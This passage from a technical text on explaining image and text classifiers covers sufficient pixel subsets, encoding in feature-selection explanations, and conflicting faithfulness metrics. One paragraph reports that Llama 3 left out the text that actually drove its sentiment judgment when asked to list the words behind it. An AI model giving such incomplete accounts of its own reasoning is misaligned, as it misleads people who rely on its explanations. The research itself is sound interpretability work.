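The search is also slow. For an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, finding one set would take about four billion runs of the network. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) therefore developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. It uses a single gradient calculation to estimate how hiding each pixel would affect the score, then hides the 100 pixels that should lower the score least. It repeats both steps until every pixel is hidden, then restores the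 pixels in the same batches until the score reaches the threshold. The sets may be larger than those from the full search, but they are still sufficient, because the method checks them by running the network.

Both versions keep the score as high as possible at every step, so they tend to hide evidence against the category early. This can leave a picture that supports the category more strongly than the original did.

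### Five per cent of a photograph

Carter and colleagues ran the original search on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. They kept the 5% of pixels that the search would have hidden last, about 51 of 1,024, and replaced the rest with the average colour. They also trained new networks entirely on such images.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
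| Complete | Chosen 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Complete | Random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

Four volunteers also classified 100 of the photographs. They averaged 19.2% correct when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People get about 94% of complete CIFAR-10 photographs right.

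The search chooses pixels that preserve whatever category the network predicted for the complete photograph, so if it always succeeds, the accuracy in the second row of the table has to match the accuracy on complete photographs. The main finding is that 5% of the pixels is almost always enough for the search to succeed. It often needed even fewer, and sets that kept the confidence at 99% or more covered only 2.2 to 2.5% of the photograph on average, or about two dozen pixels.

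Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They argue that the evidence is still real, because new networks trained on the chosen pixels can classify new images reduced in the same way.

On ImageNet, the gradient version found subsets that averaged 9% of the photograph and were enough for Inception v3 to classify it with 90% confidence. The pixels for "pizza" were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" included sky.

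The retraining results are much weaker here. Inception v3 was 77.2% accurate on complete photographs. Carter and colleagues trained and tested new networks on 10% of the pixels, and these reached 71.4% with chosen pixels and 64.5% with random ones. But the random pixels did better, with 85.4% against 83.7%, when an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the information that any tenth of a large photograph contains.

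The size of a sufficient set is also hard to interpret. Carter and colleagues found larger sets for correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs than for misclassified ones, and suggest that small sets are a warning sign. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite in the comparison of 15 ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier. They used a different search and required only that the label stay the same.

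### Pixels along the border

The pixels that the search chose for ResNet20 were concentrated along the bottom edge of the photographs. Carter and colleagues traced this pattern to the way their program broke ties, so it doesn't show that the network relies on the bottom edge. When hiding any of several pixels left the same score, the program chose between them by a fixed rule. They repeated the search on 1,000 photographs with the same network, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores to break ties at random, and the chosen pixels were then concentrated nearer the centre.

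The subset also depends on the search method. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, it tended to select pixels at the edges of the photographs, unlike the original search. They argue that both maps are accurate because both show sufficient pixels.

This is true, but it undermines one of their conclusions. The gradient version also favoured the borders of ImageNet photographs, which they take to suggest that Inception v3 "relies heavily on image backgrounds". Since the same search favoured borders on CIFAR-10 when another search did not, the ImageNet pattern may also come from the search. The network may still rely on backgrounds, but this map is poor evidence that it does.

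### From "enough" to "relied on"

The other 95% of the pixels in the complete photograph may also be enough for the label. We could check by hiding only the chosen 5%. If the label stayed the same, the network would not depend on those pixels, though it might still have used them. The full SIS procedure includes a similar check, because it keeps looking for sets until the remaining features are no longer sufficient. But on CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues looked for only one set per photograph, so even the argument from the 2018 paper does not apply to these results.

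The masked photograph is also an unfamiliar input. Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because the subsets contain only unmodified pixels from the photograph. But the search can select which pixels to hide, and hiding 95% of a photograph changes it drastically.

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) provides a direct control by applying the gradient version of SIS to a vision transformer, using four random ImageNet photographs and five random categories, including "shovel" and "black widow". For every pair of photograph and category, the search found a sparse set of pixels that gave the category a confidence of more than 90%. Wagner and colleagues had obtained a similar result with fine-grained masks on convolutional networks.

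There were only 20 combinations, but the result is still a serious problem for inferring reliance from sufficiency. If we can find "shovel" pixels in a photograph that the network does not label "shovel", then we learn little about why it labelled a photograph of a pizza "pizza" by finding "pizza" pixels there. Carter and colleagues had also shown a nonsensical sufficient set for a vision transformer, but without this comparison. It would help to know whether sets for the predicted category are consistently smaller than sets for random categories. If they are, the difference would reflect evidence in the photograph that the search did not create.

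The subsets also work poorly on other networks. ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets, but another ResNet18 with different random starting values correctly classified only 25.8% of them. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. These accuracies are well above the 10% for random pixels, so the subsets contain something that other networks respond to.

Carter and colleagues conclude that different networks rely on different signals. But the search may instead fit each subset to the quirks of one network, including how it responds to almost blank pictures. In that case, the two ResNet18 networks might use much the same evidence in complete photographs and differ mainly on masked ones.

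A subset that looks like nonsense can still show what a network relies on, because, as Carter and colleagues point out, the network may really rely on nonsensical patterns. If it does, a faithful method should report those patterns, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would give people false confidence in the network. This agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

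The defence shows only that a nonsensical explanation could be faithful. We still need evidence that the network relies on these pixels when the rest of the photograph is visible. Carter and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that apparently detected skin cancer partly from rulers, which dermatologists place beside marks they already suspect. If covering only the ruler changed the diagnosis, we would know that the diagnosis depended on it.

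### When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

Although trained networks do badly on each other's subsets, new networks can learn from them easily. Carter and colleagues used subsets chosen for one architecture to train and test the other two:

| Pixels chosen for | Accuracy of the two other architectures |
|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% and 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% and 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% and 92.6% |

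They take this as evidence that the pixels contain valid signals that do not depend on the network that chose them. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the new networks partly learned to recognise the original network's answer from the choice of pixels. This is called encoding, where the choice of visible features reveals the answer regardless of their content.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate when trained on complete photographs, but 94.9% accurate when trained on the 5% of pixels chosen for ResNet18. Removing 95% of every photograph would probably not help unless the choice of pixels revealed something about ResNet18's answer. ResNet18 had processed the complete test photographs, and the search chose the pixels that best supported its predictions. The positions of those pixels could form a recognisable pattern, or the search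 could have hidden anything that suggested another category.

Tests on complete photographs gave mixed results. If the new networks had mainly learned a code, they should do badly on these photographs, where there is no code to read. ResNet20 scored 21.0% after training on chosen pixels and 38.7% after training on random ones. But VGG16 scored higher after training on chosen pixels (41.6%) than on random ones (25.7%). As Carter and colleagues note, complete photographs are unfamiliar to all these networks, so the comparison cannot show whether they mainly learned a code.

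Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a much clearer demonstration of encoding. They studied methods that train two networks together. The selector receives the complete input and chooses which features to show, and the predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s),

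where s is the selection, m(x, s) is the masked input, q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, and R grows with the number of visible features. In one such method, INVASE, the number of visible features can vary. In another, L2X, the user fixes it in advance, which takes the place of the penalty.

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed its selector to show the predictor just one pixel per image. The predictor was 96.0% accurate. One pixel of a digit cannot contain that much information, and many of the chosen pixels were in the black background. The selector had in effect classified the digit and encoded the result in the pixel's position, and the predictor had learned this code during training.

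They prove that this is the best strategy in a simple case. Suppose the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as possible labels. The selector can then assign a different feature to each label, so it never needs to show more than one. With 10 digits and 784 pixels, there are more than enough pixels for such a code. Any penalty that grows with the number of visible features makes the code preferable to showing more of the digit.

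The same pressure makes these methods leave out control-flow features, which determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin indicates heart damage, the best evidence is a scan of the heart; otherwise, it may be a chest X-ray. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to include and then leave out the result itself. The predictor can infer from the type of image whether the troponin was abnormal, but a reader of the explanation will not learn that troponin played any part.

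In tests with artificial data, one feature determined which of the others affected the label. This feature mattered in every case, but INVASE selected it in only 38 to 47% of cases and L2X in 24 to 62%.

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible. Random masks reveal nothing about the label, so EVAL-X has no code to learn and must rely on the visible content. They also developed REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks in the same way and then trains a selector to suit it. The results on MNIST were:

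| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X did hardly better than guessing with the pixels L2X selected. This may be partly because it had trained on digits with about 392 visible pixels, so an image with only one was very unfamiliar. However, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models for particular sets of features and got similar results. Unfamiliar inputs for EVAL-X also cannot explain how L2X's own predictor reached 96% from a single pixel.

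We could run a similar check on Carter and colleagues' subsets by training a network on random 5% subsets, which would match the number of visible pixels, and testing it on the chosen ones. High accuracy would show that the content of the chosen pixels is informative, while accuracy near 50% would suggest that the retrained networks had relied on a code. We could also paint all the visible pixels the same colour and see how well a new network learns from their positions alone.

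### A definition of encoding

A hidden code is easy to recognise when only one pixel is visible, but a more plausible selection can also encode. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Suppose an explanation shows a set of features v with values a. It encodes if knowing that the method chose v tells us more about the label than the values do:

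P(y | x_v = a, the method chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

This must happen for some explanations that the method has a positive probability of giving.

In one example, three features, a, b and c, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label has a 90% chance of equaling a if c is 1, and a 90% chance of equaling b if c is 0. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

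Suppose the explanation shows a = 1. If we know only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 70%, because half the time the label depends on b instead. But if we also know how the method chooses which feature to show, we can infer that c is 1, and the probability rises to 90%. The choice depended on c, but the explanation doesn't show c. An explanation that always showed c along with the relevant feature would not encode, because it would show everything that affected the choice.

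A perturbation mask can leave out a control-flow feature in a similar way. Suppose a picture contains two animals and a coloured patch. If the patch is blue, only the top animal affects the network's label, and if it is red, only the bottom one does. Suppose the network also treats grey like blue. When the patch is blue and the replacement is grey, the smallest preservation mask shows only the top animal. That animal is sufficient for the label, but the mask doesn't show that a red patch would have made the label depend on the bottom animal.

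Puli and colleagues used pictures of this kind, with real photographs of cats and dogs, to compare tests for encoding. An explanation can get the best possible EVAL-X score only if it does not encode. But if we also limit the size of explanations, none may reach that score, and one that encodes may score higher than those that do not. Showing only the animal that mattered encodes, because the choice of animal reveals the colour, yet it scored −0.41. Always showing the bottom animal, which does not encode, scored −0.61 (higher is better).

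Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of features, beyond their values).

With α = 20, the encoding explanation's score fell to −0.87, while the other's stayed at −0.61. Puli and colleagues prove that for a large enough α, an explanation that encodes always scores lower than one that does not. In practice, both parts of the score come from trained models, which can be wrong.

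They also found that REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to prevent encoding, encodes when it can show only one patch. In every picture, it chose the animal that mattered and never showed the colour. In Jethani and colleagues' tests, REAL-X could show more features, with a penalty for doing so, and it always included the control-flow feature. So a strict limit on size can cause encoding even when the predictor has never learned a code. This matters for minimal masks, which are meant to be as small as possible.

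Language models can also produce explanations that leave out text their answers depend on. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked it to judge the opinion of the film and list all the words it had based its choice on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. Yet the second sentence must have affected its choice, because it gave "hollow" with one ending and "resplendent" with the other.

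### Can an explanation avoid giving away more than it shows?

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed that a selected set of features reveals nothing beyond the values of those features exactly when the probability of choosing the set depends only on those values. If changing a hidden feature could change the choice, the choice may reveal something about that feature.

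In their example, the label is the sum of two features, each of which is 0 or 1. The selector shows the first feature if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. It shows only 37.5% of the features on average, but anyone who knows the rule can always work out both values, and therefore the label.

The SUWR method avoids this by revealing features in rounds. Each round selects what to reveal next using only the features already visible, and revealed features stay visible. A feature that stays hidden therefore cannot have affected the selection.

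The searches for minimal masks do not meet this condition, because they use the whole photograph. In the earlier bicycle example, the mask showed the wheel if the wheel was small and the frame if the wheel was large, so a mask that shows the frame reveals that the hidden wheel is large. But this does not make the mask wrong about what is sufficient, because the network was trained before the search began and could not have learned the code. Encoding becomes a problem when researchers train new networks on masked photographs to test the masks, as Carter and colleagues did.

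The most recent work, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), tries to prevent leakage while still training the selector and predictor together. It points out that the two can easily learn a code if hidden inputs are always replaced with the same value. Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. If the selector always replaces the temperature with 0 on warm days, the predictor can infer from the 0 that the day was warm. The explanation then leaves out the temperature on those days.

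Their method instead replaces each hidden feature with a random value from the data, such as an ordinary temperature for the real one. If the predictor cannot tell replaced values from real ones, it has no code to learn. This holds exactly if each feature is either fully visible or fully hidden and the replacements fit the visible features perfectly. In practice, the method mixes each feature with its replacement in varying proportions and draws the replacements separately, so they may not fit together. A predictor could in principle notice this, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

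A related problem does affect masks for already trained networks. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that an explanation for one category can make that category seem more likely than it is by hiding evidence against it. In the paper's example, a hospital note contains "denies chest pain". The patient's probability of returning to hospital might be 55% given the full note, but appear to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies".

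The preservation game encourages this, because it rewards a high score for one category. It would explain why blurring most of the photograph raised the porcupine's score, and why all three CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on average with 5% of the pixels than with the complete photograph. Jethani and colleagues recommend explanations that keep every category's probability close to its original value. Such a mask would have to keep "denies", because leaving it out changes the prediction too much.

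## What do faithfulness scores measure, and why do they disagree?

Researchers usually compare explanations by giving each one a faithfulness score, which is meant to reflect how well the explanation matches the network's behaviour. They calculate it by hiding or keeping parts of the input and recording how f, the network's own score for the output, changes. Many such measures exist, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, often because they test different properties.

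### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined two measures that are now standard for heatmaps of images. Both rank the d pixels from most to least important. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked pixels, the measures are

Deletion = (1/d) Σₖ f(x without Sₖ),

Insertion = (1/d) Σₖ f(x with only Sₖ visible),

where k runs from 1 to d. For deletion, we hide the pixels one after another, starting with the most important, and take the average score along the way. A low value is good, because it means that the score collapsed early. For insertion, we start from a completely hidden photograph and reveal the pixels in the same order, and a high value is good. Deletion tests whether removing the top pixels changes the output, and insertion tests whether keeping them preserves it. They resemble the deletion and preservation games, except that they count regions of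 every size instead of looking for one small region.

Petsiuk and colleagues call deletion and insertion "causal metrics", arguing that removing the cause of a decision will force the network to change it. This is the but-for test, which fails when a backup cause is enough to produce the same decision. Their stronger argument is that deletion and insertion do not involve human judgement, unlike tests based on boxes drawn by people. The two metrics therefore meet Jacovi and Goldberg's condition for a test of faithfulness.

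Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they used blur, because an oval region on a plain background might look like a balloon. Blur also gave every method a higher insertion value. But a constant colour can lower the score by disrupting the network, as black patches did in the breast MRI study.

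For the cat classifier that needs either the face (B) or both the ears and the tail (A and C), let f be 1 for "cat" and 0 otherwise. Three of the possible rankings get these values:

| Ranking | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 1/3 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, C, B | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Deletion gives the first two rankings the same score, because both have hidden A and B after two steps. Insertion gives them different scores, because B alone is enough and A alone is not. The first ranking has the best possible value on both measures, but it has the same values even for the third network, where B played no part in the answer.

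With real heatmaps, the two measures also tend to reward different shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the original photograph and insertion from a blank image. When little is visible, a spread-out map adds useful secondary information, which raises the insertion value. Sharper maps do better on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because it tests the network on inputs closer to the original. The inputs are closer in the first steps, which matter most when the score collapses early, but the later steps of deletion also use nearly blank images.

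### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text, the usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. The measures apply to a selected set of words R:

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R),

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R).

Sufficiency is the loss from keeping only R, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the loss from removing R, so a high value is good. The same formulas work for patches of a photograph. In this table, the first classifier needs B or both A and C, and the second needs both A and C:

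| Classifier | Selected set | Sufficiency (0 is ideal) | Comprehensiveness (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, or A and C | {B} | 0 | 0 |
| B, or A and C | {A, C} | 0 | 0 |
| B, or A and C | {A, B} | 0 | 1 |
| B, or A and C | {A, B, C} | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | {A} | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | {A, C} | 0 | 1 |

For the first classifier, {B} and {A, B} score equally well on sufficiency, but {B} has the worst possible comprehensiveness score and {A, B} has the best. A method that correctly finds a minimal sufficient set therefore scores badly on comprehensiveness whenever the rest of the input is also enough to produce the answer. For the second classifier, {A} has the best possible comprehensiveness score but the worst possible sufficiency score.

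Comprehensiveness can even penalise a correct account of the evidence a network used. In Network 2, B alone caused the answer, because detecting B switched off the branch for A and C. An explanation that reports only B gets a comprehensiveness of 0. Adding A, which was not a cause, raises the score to 1.

Selecting the whole input gets a perfect score on both measures, so a fair comparison has to control for the size of the selection. For methods that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues either select as many top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

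DeYoung and colleagues found that the two measures can conflict on real networks. They ranked words either by gradients or by attention, the weights a network gives different words when it combines information. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention did better on sufficiency in five of them, although only by 0.009 to 0.015. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, while sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.112 for gradients and 0.097 for attention. The measures don't always conflict, since LIME, which they also tested, did better than gradients and attention on both measures in six datasets.

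Some of the sufficiency values were negative, which means that the network was more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text. The formula scores this as better than leaving its confidence unchanged, so it gives better scores to explanations that leave out evidence against the answer, as the preservation game does.

DeYoung and colleagues say the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question. They did not apply these measures to systems that first select some text and then predict from that text alone, because they consider such systems faithful by construction. These systems can still encode information in their choice of text.

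### Infidelity

Some explanations give each feature a number instead of just selecting features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test whether these numbers predict the size of changes in the score. Let φ be the list of numbers and I a random change to the input. The measure is

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The predicted fall in the score is φ·I, which multiplies each feature's change by the number φ assigns to it and adds up the results. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower values are better. A plain mask doesn't give a predicted fall, so we have to assign numbers to its features before we can apply this measure.

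The result depends on which changes we include. In the first cat classifier, let each patch have the value 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden:

- If I hides one patch at a time, the score never falls. The numbers (0, 0, 0) for A, B and C therefore have an infidelity of 0, which is perfect.
- If I always hides all three patches together, the score falls by 1. Any numbers that add up to 1 are then perfect, including (1, 0, 0), which gives all the credit to A.
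- If I hides random combinations with the weights that define Shapley values, the best numbers are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

More generally, Yeh and colleagues prove that gradients, occlusion of single features and Shapley values are each optimal for some choice of I. They reasonably see infidelity as a common framework for existing methods and a way to design new ones. But their result also means that anyone who uses infidelity to compare methods can largely determine the winner by choosing I.

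### Three explanations and three winners

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they rank some two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

Their proof uses an input with four features, which has a score of 20. Hiding one feature at a time gives these scores:

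| Hidden feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Fall from 20 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When only two features are visible, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The example compares three explanations. Infidelity hides one feature at a time and uses all four numbers in each explanation, while the other two measures use only the two highest-ranked features.

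| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations scores best on one measure. The first exactly matches the drops in score from hiding single features, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features alone have a score of only 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. For the third explanation, hiding features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, so its comprehensiveness is also 20 − 1 = 19, which is the best of the three.

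The network in the example behaves normally, in that revealing a feature never lowers its score. The example also has no noise and no uncertainty about what replaces a hidden feature, so more data or better estimates would not resolve the disagreement. The proof shows that such conflicts can occur, but not that they are common.

### What does an explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues divide a measure into three components to find where measures differ. The comparisons are the altered inputs we run the network on. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a good response to each input. The aggregation is how we combine the assessments into one number.

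Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, with the input without the selected features, and assesses it by the fall in the score, so there is nothing to combine. Sufficiency uses a different comparison, and a high score is better instead of a low one. Infidelity makes many comparisons, assesses each by its squared prediction error and takes the average. The related faithfulness correlation hides random sets of features and correlates the falls in the score with the sums of the hidden features' numbers. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight measures in this way and show that each description ranks explanations exactly as the original measure does.

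They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". It requires an explanation to be accurate about the network, but a highlighted region can be read in more than one way. It could mean that the region is enough for the output, or that the output depends on it. We can check whether the explanation is accurate only after we decide how to read it, and the right reading depends on what people will use the explanation for. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey explanation methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and similarly argue that no method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report the assumptions together with the heatmap.

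This account convincingly explains why sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ, but it is less convincing as an account of faithfulness in general. Shanklin and colleagues consider another explanation, that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. Some might require the network's internal computation to run through the features in the explanation, while others might only require the score to fall when we remove those features. They reject this explanation because all eight measures judge accuracy by the network's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their framework admits only measures that do this, so it excludes the first, stricter idea from the start and cannot show that researchers agree on what faithfulness is.

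The omission matters because every such measure gives an explanation the same score for all three cat networks, even though the networks used different evidence.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that lenders in the United States must send when they refuse someone credit. A notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to the official interpretation of the rules, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

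Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons automatically. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (borrowing most of the available credit) together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to history and utilisation, so a notice that lists the two largest factors names late payments and inquiries. But if the lender had wrongly recorded utilisation as high, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either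 named factor, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

We can also compare pairs of reasons by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The applicant's score is 9.5 points above the reference.

| Reasons named | Points left if only these stay | Points removed if we correct these |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| Utilisation and late payments | 3 | 7 |

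The first pair scores best on sufficiency because it keeps the most points by itself. The third pair ties with history and late payments for the best comprehensiveness score, because correcting one of the two interacting factors removes all 4 of their joint points. Comprehensiveness is more useful here for an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that notices should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one. Overdetermination is again a problem: if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would get any credit. They are firmer that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant was refused instead of approved. The bank's researchers allow for this, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, with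 a favourable value at the 75th percentile for every factor.

The aim of preventing discrimination is harder to meet. The rules concern factors the lender "actually considered", but outputs alone may not reveal whether a factor such as nationality affected the decision, as in the earlier example of a refused loan.

### How reliable are the measures?

A measure should at least give consistent results for the property it tests. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with methods from psychological testing. They compared four explanation methods on one small network, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and included as a baseline an edge detector that has no access to the network.

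They treated each image as a rater who ranks the methods, and calculated how well the raters agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A method that ranks above another on average may therefore easily rank below it on the next image.

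A low α could mean that different methods are more faithful on different images, so it doesn't prove that a measure is wrong. Two other results are stronger evidence of a problem. When Tomsett and colleagues hid the most important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, the method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient scored best. When they hid the least important pixels first, that method scored worst, and the edge detector was among the best. They suggest that the edge detector did well because it ranks flat areas of colour as unimportant, and hiding those areas removes little information. So an explanation can score very well on this measure without containing any information about the network.

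The values for individual images conflicted too. With a good explanation, the score should fall a lot when we hide the most important pixels and only a little when we hide the least important ones. The two falls should therefore be negatively correlated if both versions measure the same thing, but they were positively correlated for all five methods, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. One likely reason is that the network loses confidence easily on some images, whatever we hide. Differences between images would then depend more on the network's fragility than on the explanations.

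Tomsett and colleagues warn that their results show what can go wrong with such measures and may not apply to other networks. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) is a broader study, with 14 explanation methods and eight datasets. Most pairs of different measures again had fairly low correlations, but versions of the same measure with different replacements usually agreed well. Unlike in the earlier study, hiding the most important pixels first and hiding the least important first gave largely redundant results. Some of the earlier problems may therefore have been specific to one network, but different measures disagreed in both studies.

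Gevaert and colleagues also found that, on larger images, methods that produce coarse maps did well on some measures and methods that produce fine-grained maps did well on others. *Making Sense of Dependence* describes the same kind of difference between insertion and deletion.

Newer studies have found similar problems. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for networks that label every pixel of an image. A method that hides regions one at a time did best on deletion, but a gradient method with broader maps did best on insertion, so they decided not to rank methods by insertion alone. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some faithfulness measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

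*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how classifiers are trained so that rankings of explanation methods are more consistent across images. Like Counterfactual Training, this helps only people who are willing to use the new network.

A measure can also be consistent without being valid. For example, a measure that ranked the edge detector first on every image would have an α of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which uses two of the same tests, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

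### Judging a mask by what it was optimised for

Many explanation methods optimise the same quantity that researchers later use to evaluate them. Deletion masks, for example, should do well on comprehensiveness, and preservation masks on sufficiency. It is therefore close to circular to conclude from these scores that the masks are more faithful than gradients, which nobody optimised for either measure.

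Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, make the connection explicit. They define faithfulness as the insertion value minus the deletion value and train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce heatmaps that do well on it. The classifier itself stays fixed. For each training photograph, the method works as follows:

1. Ra-NEM produces a heatmap from the classifier's internal representations.
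2. The program picks a random number k, keeps roughly the top k pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise.
3. It adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the classifier's original label.

Because k varies, Ra-NEM has to find a ranking that works at every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking gives the best set of every size if the best set of k pixels is always part of the best set of k + 1. They admit that this condition is unrealistic for many networks. Suppose patch B alone has a score of 0.6, adding either A or C to it changes nothing, and A and C together have a score of 0.9. The best single patch is B, but the best pair is {A, C}, so no single ranking gives both.

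On 1,000 ImageNet photographs not used in training, Ra-NEM had an average faithfulness of 0.494 across four classifiers. The next best method averaged 0.455, but over only three of them. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. So optimising for a measure does not guarantee the highest score on it. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts each heatmap directly, without testing the classifier on masked versions of the new photograph.

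They defend their target by arguing that the best possible curve keeps as much of the output as possible at every size, which many explanation methods already try to do. The charge of circularity also has a good answer. If a mask is taken to show only that certain pixels are enough to keep the output, then keeping those pixels and running the network tests this directly, even though the search was aiming for that result. A mask that passes is at least correct about the quantity it was optimised for, given the replacement used in the test.

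Treating the result as evidence for a different claim, such as that the network used those pixels, is circular. To support such a claim, we need tests that the method was not optimised for. Møller and colleagues ran one by hiding pixels in order of importance until the classifier's label changed. On ResNet-50, they had to hide 16.8% of the input with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24.2% with RISE's and 31.3% with that of integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the photograph. On another classifier, ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%.

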